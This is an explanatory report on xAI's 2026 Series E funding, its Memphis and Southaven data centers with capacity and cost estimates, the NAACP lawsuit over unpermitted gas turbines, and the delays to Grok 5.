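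The argument is weaker for Nvidia's other support for customers, because a guarantor can end up paying large sums long after it has booked the sale, while a shareholder can lose only what it has invested. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate's data centers in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia has also promised to rent $36 billion of computing power from cloud companies that buy its products, unless they find other customers for it.

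According to TechSpot, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that today's AI startups are the first to need tens of billions of dollars before they can make a profit, and that someone has to fund them. xAI is a good example, since the AI segment's capital expenditure alone was about four times its revenue in 2025. Huang's answer explains why xAI needed money, but not why its chip supplier should have provided it.

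A better defense is that customers have since appeared. Revenue from customers who are not investors is the best evidence that the funding did not hide weak demand, and Beren reported that SpaceX's AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, brought in $7.6 billion in its latest quarter, up 830%. Much of that business runs on Nvidia hardware. This makes xAI look more like the startup in the example that expands than the one that fails, although one strong quarter does not guarantee that the chips will earn back their cost.

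Nvidia pointed to the variety of its customers. Huang said in August 2026 that a single lab had driven the expansion a year earlier, but that several leading developers and many startups were now growing at once. Having more varied customers would reduce the damage to Nvidia if one of them failed, though it would help less if they all depended on the same investors.

Nvidia is also trying to bring in more outside money. It has formed six partnerships with large financial institutions, including Apollo, to finance AI computing. Together they aim to raise more than $500 billion from third parties. If those investors take most of the risk, the financing will be less circular, and they will have their own reasons to check whether the customers can pay. But if Nvidia has to guarantee the payments, it will still bear much of the risk.

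## What did xAI build around Memphis, and how far did the money go?

When xAI announced the Series E, it had about 340,000 GPUs in two Memphis data centers. By the end of November 2026 it had roughly 810,000 (calculated), and the complex had spread into Mississippi. At typical prices, $20 billion would have paid for about a third of that complex. The same sum would have covered the AI segment's capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings) only until about June 2026.

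Most independent figures for these sites come from Epoch AI. AI chips give off so much heat that data centers usually keep their cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count cooling fans to estimate a site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers, not counting cooling. If they know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server needs and add 14% for other computing equipment.

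The researchers trust chip counts more than fan counts. Their estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates describe capacity, and a data center's average use is typically only 60–80% of that.

### Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and estimates that the site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by 2 September, 131 days later. SpaceX gives the time as 122 days, which is close enough to be believable.

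By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. In July xAI added 30,000 B200s from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. These made up 13% of the GPUs but provided 28% of the computing power (calculated).

Colossus 1 has hardly grown since then. Epoch AI puts it at 340 megawatts of IT power and estimates that it cost $12.9 billion. In September and October 2025 Epoch's power estimate fell to 268 megawatts, because xAI had removed some cooling units and did not seem to have connected a new substation. About a quarter of the site's computing capacity may have been unavailable for a few weeks that autumn. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's capacity.

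### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, next to the Mississippi border. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI began clearing land there in February 2025 and had the first cluster of about 110,000 GPUs running in October.

SpaceX says it brought that first cluster online in 91 days. Epoch AI's dates are nearly eight months apart, so SpaceX must have started counting well after the land clearing. SpaceX compares its speed with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's advantage because xAI started with existing buildings at both sites, but the construction was still very fast.

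The site had not grown by 13 January 2026, a week after xAI announced the Series E, although more cooling equipment was going up. Most of the expansion came in the following months.

| Colossus 2 | GPUs | H100 equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
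| End of November 2026 | about 584,000 (calculated) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about $47 billion (calculated) |
| February 2027, projected in August 2026 | about 722,000 (calculated) | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The GPU counts up to June come from SpaceX's prospectus, which gives the size of each cluster. The two calculated counts assume xAI kept adding Blackwell chips.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2's power capacity at 946 megawatts, which made it the largest data center in Epoch AI's database. By 6 November, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At the end of November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which put it back in first place.

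In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), but Epoch AI found only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

SpaceX's prospectus also contradicts Musk. It gives about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and 2 together on 31 March, more than two months after he claimed that much for Colossus 2 alone. If cooling counts toward the total, Colossus 2 probably passed a gigawatt between April and June.

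### The building in Mississippi

A week before announcing the Series E, xAI had bought a third building, which Musk named MACROHARDRR. It adjoins Colossus 2 but is in Southaven, Mississippi, and Musk wrote that it would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). The building is a former warehouse of about 810,000 square feet, according to Cleanview.

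On 8 January 2026, two days after the Series E announcement, Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves said xAI would spend $20 billion in Southaven. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves (2026) called this the largest economic development project in the state's history. xAI planned to start operations in February, according to Area Development's *xAI Plans Southaven, Mississippi, Data Center Operations* (2026), and the state had approved it for a data center incentive.

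xAI raised $20 billion from investors in the Series E, and it also planned to spend $20 billion on one project in Southaven, Mississippi. It never said that the round would pay for Southaven, and it had other expenses, including the rest of Colossus 2.

The warehouse is now operating, and SpaceX counts it as part of Colossus 2, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. xAI started work on two more Southaven data centers in 2026. Much of what people call the Memphis or Tennessee project is therefore in Mississippi, including gas turbines that help power Colossus 2.

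It is hard to tell how much of the $20 billion xAI has spent in Southaven. Epoch AI has no separate entry for the warehouse, and it generally treats buildings with the same owner as one data center if they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Southaven warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Memphis, Tennessee | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi |
| Opening | August to September 2024 | October 2025 | 2026 (planned for February) |
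| xAI's claim or plan in January 2026 | Already built | 550,000 GPUs and 1 gigawatt | $20 billion, to bring all sites to nearly 2 gigawatts |
| GPUs, November 2026 | about 230,000 | about 584,000 (calculated) | No separate figure |
| IT power, November 2026 | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | No separate figure |
| Estimated cost | $12.9 billion | about $47 billion (calculated) | No separate figure |

### Did xAI have a million H100 equivalents?

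xAI probably had less computing capacity at the end of 2025 than its post claimed for that date. Epoch AI's figures for the two sites add up to about 554,000 H100 equivalents, a little over half of what xAI claimed.

Epoch AI compares each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 5.0 × 10^15, so it counts as 2.53 H100s.

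| Chips at the end of 2025 | Number | H100 equivalents per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s at Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 1.00 | 200,000 |
| B200s at Colossus 1 | 30,000 | 2.53 | 76,000 |
| Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 | 110,000 | 2.53 | 278,000 |
| **Total (calculated)** | **340,000** | | **554,000** |

This is why the unit differs so much from a count of chips. In 2025 xAI installed 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, which was fewer than it had at Colossus 1 but provided slightly more computing power. The unit also leaves out differences that matter in practice. For example, an H200 counts the same as an H100, even though its extra memory lets it run some models faster.

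Nvidia's product names add to the confusion. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but people in the industry often use "GB200" to mean a single GPU. SpaceX's prospectus describes the first Colossus 2 cluster as having 110,000 "GB200 processors" and 210 megawatts of compute power. Epoch AI takes this to mean 110,000 GPUs. Split among 220,000 GPUs, 210 megawatts would give each less than a kilowatt, about half of what a GPU and its share of the server need. Even with 220,000 GPUs in that cluster, xAI's total would have been only about 832,000 H100 equivalents.

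xAI may have used a different conversion. To reach a million, each of its 140,000 Blackwell GPUs would have had to count as about 5.7 H100s. Blackwell chips run faster in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so a conversion based on that could explain much of the difference. It would be a generous way to count, however, since developers mostly train leading models with 8-bit arithmetic, as far as Epoch AI knows.

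xAI may also have counted chips that it had installed but not yet switched on. SpaceX later used a measure called "nameplate compute draw", which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw, whether or not they are running. It gave 1.0 gigawatt for the end of March 2026 and 1.4 for the end of June. On a comparable basis, Epoch AI's estimates come to about 0.73 gigawatts in early April and 1.13 in June (calculated).

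SpaceX's figure was about 0.27 gigawatts higher than Epoch AI's both times, enough for roughly 140,000 Blackwell GPUs. Some of those chips may not have had power or cooling yet, or Epoch AI may have missed a building. Epoch AI's estimate rose by about the same amount in late November, so it may have been adding equipment that SpaceX had already counted.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 832,000 H100 equivalents in April 2026 and 1,388,000 in June, so it passed a million roughly three to five months after its January post.

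xAI's other claim, that Colossus I and II were the world's largest AI supercomputers, doesn't fit the estimates either. Epoch AI lists the New Carlisle site at 470,000 H100 equivalents on 23 December 2025, well above either Colossus site. Microsoft's data center in Atlanta was also larger than each of them. Colossus 1 had held the record from September 2024 until June 2025, and Colossus 2 took it in mid-2026. In January xAI could claim first place only by adding its two sites together.

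### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power. The chips account for most of this.

| | Cost per gigawatt | Share of cost | What $20 billion would buy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips, and networking | $26 billion | 68% | 0.77 gigawatts |
| Buildings, land and utility works, including power | $12 billion | 32% | 1.67 gigawatts |
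| **Complete data center** | **$38 billion** | **100%** | **0.53 gigawatts** |

Half a gigawatt is about one and a half times the size of Colossus 1. At this price, all of xAI's Memphis capacity at the end of 2025 would have cost about $22 billion, slightly more than the $20 billion it raised. By late November 2026, that total had reached about $60 billion (calculated).

Epoch AI uses the same price per gigawatt everywhere, so its cost estimates do not reflect any discounts xAI negotiated. They also include chips that someone else paid for, such as those xAI rents from Valor's vehicles.

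xAI probably built more cheaply than average. An early draft of SpaceX's prospectus said that the first two clusters at Colossus II had cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX later removed the figure and wrote only that its construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

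The $2.7 million cannot include the chips. At that price the whole first cluster would have cost $567 million, or about $5,200 per GPU, but Valor's fund paid $5.4 billion for a single batch of equipment. This undermines Morningstar's claim that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. SpaceX could perhaps recover the cost of the buildings that quickly, but not the cost of the GPUs.

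If SpaceX's draft was right about construction costs, a gigawatt would cost xAI about $29 billion, and the Series E would buy 0.7 gigawatts instead of 0.53. The saving is limited because xAI would still have to pay for the chips.

SpaceX's accounts provide another check on Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two sites. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure from 2023 to 2025 was $18.8 billion, 14% less than Epoch AI's estimate of $22 billion. By the end of June 2026 the total had reached $42.4 billion, 13% less than Epoch AI's $48.7 billion. The comparison is rough, since SpaceX also spent money on unfinished buildings and some bills arrive late, but Epoch AI's estimates seem to be about right.

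### How long could $20 billion last?

Capital expenditure in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $5.6 billion in 2024 to $12.7 billion in 2025. The segment spent another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next* (2026). Its quarterly spending then doubled to $15.8 billion in the second quarter, which was 86% of SpaceX's total capital expenditure (Tunguz, 2026).

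At the first-quarter pace, $20 billion would cover just under eight months of AI capital expenditure. A second estimate accounts for running costs by adding the segment's operating loss, which was $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the loss narrowed to $1.3 billion in the second quarter as revenue from renting out computers grew.

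| If spending continued at the pace of | $20 billion would cover capital expenditure for (calculated) | Capital expenditure and operating losses for (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18.9 months | 12.6 months |
| First quarter of 2026 | 7.8 months | 5.9 months |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3.8 months | 3.5 months |

The estimates that include operating losses understate how long the money would last, because those losses include depreciation. When xAI buys a GPU, it counts the full price as capital expenditure, then spreads the same price over the years it uses the chip as depreciation. Adding operating losses to capital expenditure therefore counts some of the price twice.

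In 2025 the segment lost only $1.2 billion before depreciation, stock awards and restructuring. On that basis, $20 billion would have lasted about 17 months. At the rate for the first quarter of 2026, it would have lasted between 5.9 and 7.8 months. In the second quarter the segment made a profit of $1.15 billion on this measure, which would have made the money last 4.1 months.

Another estimate uses the segment's actual spending. If xAI had set aside the whole $20 billion on 1 January 2026 and used it only for AI capital expenditure, the money would have run out around 10 June, or around 22 May if it had also covered the full operating losses. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

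xAI did not really put the money aside, and it had other sources of cash. Investors had already bought $13.5 billion of Series E stock by the end of December, and the company was also receiving revenue and financing from leases. After the merger, it could draw on SpaceX's cash as well.

Money is interchangeable, so no building in Memphis can be attributed specifically to the Series E. Even if xAI had kept the Series E money in a separate account and spent it all on chips, that would have freed other money for salaries.

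Without the round, xAI might have had to delay part of Colossus 2. It was already paying 12.5% interest on some of its debt, so borrowing $20 billion instead of raising it as equity would have been expensive. But the delay might have been short, since SpaceX took over the funding within weeks.

SpaceX's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $19.6 billion, nearly as much as the Series E raised, though this included spending on rockets and satellites (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

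### The next targets

In August 2026 Musk told analysts that SpaceX had a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027. Even with delays, he expected it to reach close to 15, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported a lower figure the same day, up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027. The figures could be consistent, since cooling also uses power and SpaceX could have electricity ready before the chips arrive.

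xAI's earlier claims and targets are a reason to expect delays but not to dismiss the plans.

| Claim or target | What happened |
|---|---|
| One million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 | About 554,000 then; passed a million between April and June 2026 |
| Colossus 2 at 1 gigawatt in January 2026 | 239 MW of IT power then; 946 MW in June and 1,246 MW in late November |
| One million GPUs at Colossus, reported in November 2025 | About 810,000 a year later (calculated) |
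| Nearly 2 gigawatts across all sites, announced in December 2025 | About 1.6 gigawatts of IT power by late November 2026 (calculated) |
| More than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, announced in August | Not yet due |

Musk tends to announce a capacity several months before xAI has it, but xAI has usually reached it. Few companies have built so much so quickly.

SpaceX's computing capacity grew 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026, from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts. If it has 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach that year's target of 10. Most of the new capacity would have to come from sites other than Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to have only about 1.5 gigawatts when the current construction is finished.

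The Decoder estimated that SpaceX's goals could also require more than two million of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs. Musk said SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percentage" of its GPUs in 2027, which is vaguer than a firm order.

Expanding from 2 to 10 gigawatts would cost about $304 billion at Epoch AI's price, or $230 billion at the construction cost in SpaceX's draft (both calculated). SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash and securities in August. Analysts expected its capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to Gerut. The analysts seem to assume that SpaceX will miss the target, or that other companies will buy many of the chips and rent them to it. At Epoch AI's price, another $20 billion round would pay for about a fifteenth of the expansion.

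## How are the data centers powered, and who objects?

Colossus 1 runs mainly on the public grid. Colossus 2 depends on a gas power plant a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI assembled the plant without air permits for the turbines it installed from August 2025 onward. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the plant in April 2026, and on 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case.

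### Why xAI burned gas on site

xAI could get chips faster than it could get electricity. A utility that takes on a customer the size of a city may first have to build lines, substations and power plants, which can take years. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reported that the grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. The first three reached Southaven on 1 August 2025, and Colossus 2's first cluster was running in October.

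Cleanview, an energy data firm, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2's first cluster, with about 239 megawatts of IT power, could earn roughly $200 million to $240 million a month (calculated). xAI's sales, excluding X's advertising, were only about $0.5 billion a year at the end of 2025, or less than $1 million per megawatt at its two sites (calculated). xAI still had good reasons to hurry, because its chips were losing value whether or not they had power, and its rivals were ahead.

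xAI had already tried gas at Colossus 1. It originally planned to run that site off the grid on leased turbines, according to Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a summary of a CNBC documentary. The computers' uneven demand damaged the turbines, so xAI turned to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, and kept turbines and batteries as backup.

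This account is secondhand but plausible. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they tend to pause and restart together, and a turbine cannot change its output as fast. Batteries can absorb these swings in demand, which may be one reason xAI bought so many from Tesla. The problem evidently did not rule out gas, though, because xAI later relied on it for a much larger site.

### The Southaven plant

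MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, bought the Southaven site in July 2025. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) shows how quickly the plant grew, using aerial photographs and emails between xAI's consultant and Mississippi regulators.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | about 400 MW |
| January 2026 | 27 | at least 495 MW |
| April 2026 | 33 | – |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW |

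The July figures come from Gaffney, who attributed the count of 69 to Mississippi regulators. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) gave a count of 59 on 14 July, based on communications between regulators and xAI. The two counts may refer to different dates, but each is about twice what xAI had previously acknowledged.

By July the plant's capacity was comparable to that of Mississippi's largest power stations. It was about twice Colossus 2's IT power at both the start and middle of 2026 (calculated). That is enough to run the computers and their cooling with some turbines in reserve, so Colossus 2 could probably have run on gas alone.

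### Did the turbines need permits?

Under the Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution. If the source could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, the company must also install the best available pollution controls. States run much of this system under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves.

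Shelby County, which includes Memphis, gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, with a calculated combined capacity of about 195 megawatts. The county required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which passes exhaust over a catalyst and often removes more than 90% of the nitrogen oxides. xAI had installed turbines there before it had the permit and, according to Owen, ran 35 of them.

Mississippi's environmental regulator, by contrast, treated the turbines planned for Southaven as exempt. It told xAI so on 29 July 2025, four days after the company informed it of the plans. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the regulator's reasons. The turbines were "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be there for less than 12 months.

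Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources but do not define the term. EPA's definition covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and "nonroad engines", such as the portable generators that power construction tools. An engine does not count as nonroad if EPA's performance standards for stationary sources apply to it, and those standards cover gas turbines as large as xAI's.

The turbines are also hard to call "mobile." The smallest model at Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI placed the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas pipes, water pipes and transformers.

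The argument that the turbines are "temporary" is even weaker. Mississippi's list of 15 exemptions includes none for temporary equipment, and the rules provide for permits for temporary facilities. The first turbines also reached the regulator's 12-month limit in August 2026, so any that remained after that no longer met the state's condition for exempting them.

In January 2026, the EPA updated its turbine standards and wrote that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Simon (2026) reported for the news outlet Floodlight, in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, that thermal drone footage from nearly two weeks later shows xAI still running turbines.

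On 11 March 2026, Mississippi issued an air permit for a different set of turbines at the site. MZX Tech had applied for it in August 2025, proposing 41 turbines with pollution controls. The NAACP had objected that the draft permit left out the 27 turbines already there. The permit does not settle the dispute over those 27, because under Mississippi's rules a later permit does not excuse a company for building without one.

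### The lawsuit

The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue over violations when regulators do not. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued under this provision on 14 April 2026, represented by two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. They asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and the required controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

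The penalties alone were unlikely to worry xAI much. At the maximum rate, one violation would cost about $45 million a year (calculated). Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year, against the $20 billion xAI had just raised. A shutdown order would do far more damage, since Colossus 2 could lose its main source of power. In May the NAACP asked the court to order a shutdown while the case continued, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 August.

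On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff so that it could dismiss the case. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice mainly argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so a private group cannot seek penalties payable to the US Treasury when the government objects. The motion does not rest on the claim that the turbines are mobile. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in July, in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*, that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion.

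The department also made a national security argument. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief AI officer called Grok one of only three leading proprietary models suitable for critical work on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks. The officer credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, and warned that limiting Grok's power supply or reserve computing capacity would severely affect many military tools.

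This is good evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs the Southaven turbines. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, so xAI's owner evidently thought it could spare a data center. The department also told the court that its reasons for wanting the case dismissed were not open to review.

Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's motion on 19 October. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it could end the suit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

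On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the NAACP had the right to sue, that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, and that citizen suits did not usurp the executive's power, because plaintiffs sue "on their own behalf, in their own name". xAI had argued that it relied on the state regulator's letter (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this did not bind the court.

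Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but her ruling rejects the company's main reason for not getting permits. A higher court could still disagree with her. xAI had also asked the regional federal appeals court to pause the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

### How much pollution?

Most of the published figures are estimates of potential emissions, meaning what the turbines could release in a year at full capacity. The NAACP's numbers for the unpermitted turbines come from its own engineering expert. The figure for the permitted turbines comes from MZX Tech's consultant.

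| Tons a year | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 turbines without permits | 1,733 | 588 | 182 |
| 33 turbines without permits | 2,508 | 837 | 236 |
| The fleet with a permit | about 425 | – | – |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog. Fine particles increase the risk of heart and lung disease. The NAACP also estimated that the 27 turbines could emit about 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

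Only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which helps explain why the 33 could emit about six times as much nitrogen oxide as the larger permitted fleet (calculated). The bigger turbines used water injection, which also limits nitrogen oxides, but the NAACP argued that this fell short of what a permit would require.

Later estimates are higher because the plant kept growing. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The carbon monoxide estimates are less consistent. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, put carbon monoxide emissions from about half of the 59 turbines at 4,000 tons, nearly five times the NAACP's figure for 33 turbines, although their nitrogen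 oxide estimates match.

The NAACP called the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses the plant's potential emissions but the next-largest source's actual emissions, which were 743 tons. When Southaven had 27 turbines, Colossus 2 had only enough computers to use about half of their capacity. If emissions fell in proportion, the plant would have released around 840 tons a year (calculated). It would still rank first, but narrowly, and it could have emitted less by running the turbines that had SCR first.

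MZX Tech's consultant also modelled the spread of pollution from the permitted fleet and found that it would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide which projects need closer study, so exceeding one does not mean that the air is unsafe. The NAACP infers that the turbines without permits affect at least as wide an area. That is reasonable because those turbines emit more, but the consultant did not model them.

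Monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to ozone, so they could make this worse. But the number of high-ozone days in the county had already been rising since 2019, six years before the turbines arrived.

The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. About 39% of Southaven's residents are Black. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that across the state line, about 94% of Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black. Living close to the plant is only a rough guide to who breathes its exhaust, since wind and stack height also matter.

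None of these studies measured how much turbine pollution reached people nearby or whether more of them became ill. One reason is the lack of permits, which would have required xAI to monitor emissions.

### Noise

For many neighbors, the noise is the more obvious problem. Gaffney described it as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves, and wrote that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, said the noise kept her children awake. A nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines told the NAACP that she wore earplugs to sleep.

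Residents have filed a separate lawsuit, a proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX, claiming that the plant has reduced their quality of life and their home values (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies asked the court to throw out several claims, which they said rested on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

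### The case for the plant

Mississippi's government supports xAI. In a letter the Justice Department filed with its motion, Governor Tate Reeves warned that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". xAI had promised to spend $20 billion in Southaven. The passages the department quoted contain no figures for jobs or tax revenue. The state had also approved the project for an incentive, which would reduce the state's net benefit.

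Southaven's residents also live with the noise from a plant that partly serves another state. But a data center that generates its own electricity leaves more grid power for everyone else.

xAI can also fairly point out that it asked the regulator before it installed the turbines and received written approval. That could count in its favor if the court sets penalties. It is a weaker excuse for expanding the plant after January 2026, when EPA had publicly explained that it considered such turbines stationary.

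Replacing the temporary turbines with the permitted fleet would cut potential nitrogen oxide emissions to about a quarter of what the NAACP estimated for the original 27, but xAI would still rely on gas. According to press accounts of the SpaceX prospectus, the company plans to buy $2.8 billion worth of turbines, equal to 14% of the money raised in the Series E.

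## What happened to Grok after the round?

xAI said in its Series E announcement that Grok 5 was in training and that new consumer and enterprise products would follow. The products arrived, but by 7 December 2026 xAI had not released Grok 5 and had instead released five updates to Grok 4. By the end of March, all 11 researchers who had founded the company with Musk had left. Regulators in several countries were also investigating the sexualized images that Grok was producing when xAI announced the round.

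xAI changed its name twice during the year, to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

### The wait for Grok 5

Musk has given at least three release dates for Grok 5. In 2025 he said it would arrive before the end of the year and be "crushingly good", according to Teslarati. The target then moved to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On 10 November 2026 he suggested it might need another two or three months, which would mean January or February 2027.

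Musk had described the model in November 2025 at a conference held by Baron Capital, a Series E investor. He said it would have 6 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. That was twice as many as either Grok 3 or Grok 4. He also gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

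In April 2026 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. The model "in training" in January may therefore not be the one xAI releases as Grok 5.

Two later decisions may have added to the delay. In August, Musk said Grok 5 would also learn from the data SpaceX had produced over 25 years. In December, according to 凤凰网, he said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs Grok.

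### What xAI released instead

| Model | Release date | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | The last main update before the round |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Aimed at coding and office work |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Gains partly from longer training |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 2.1 trillion parameters, according to Musk |
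| Grok 4.8 | Not released by 6 December 2026 | 2.5 trillion parameters, according to Musk |
| Grok 5 | Not released by 7 December 2026 | Possibly 6 or 10 trillion parameters |

xAI trained Grok 4.5 together with Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Musk called it "an Opus-class model", comparing it with Anthropic's Opus family, but faster and cheaper. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI published a chart in which it beat Opus 4.8 on several tests. xAI chose those tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than results from outsiders.

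Grok 4.6 came out five weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that one of the main improvements came from training the previous model further. Grok 4.6 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an AI performance index, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). Cognition, an AI startup, ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

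Musk told Cognition in a reply that Grok 4.7 would surpass all existing models, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. He had also promised that it would use tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, more efficiently. Instead, it used more tokens than Grok 4.6 on the same tasks. The price per token stayed the same, so those tasks cost customers more.

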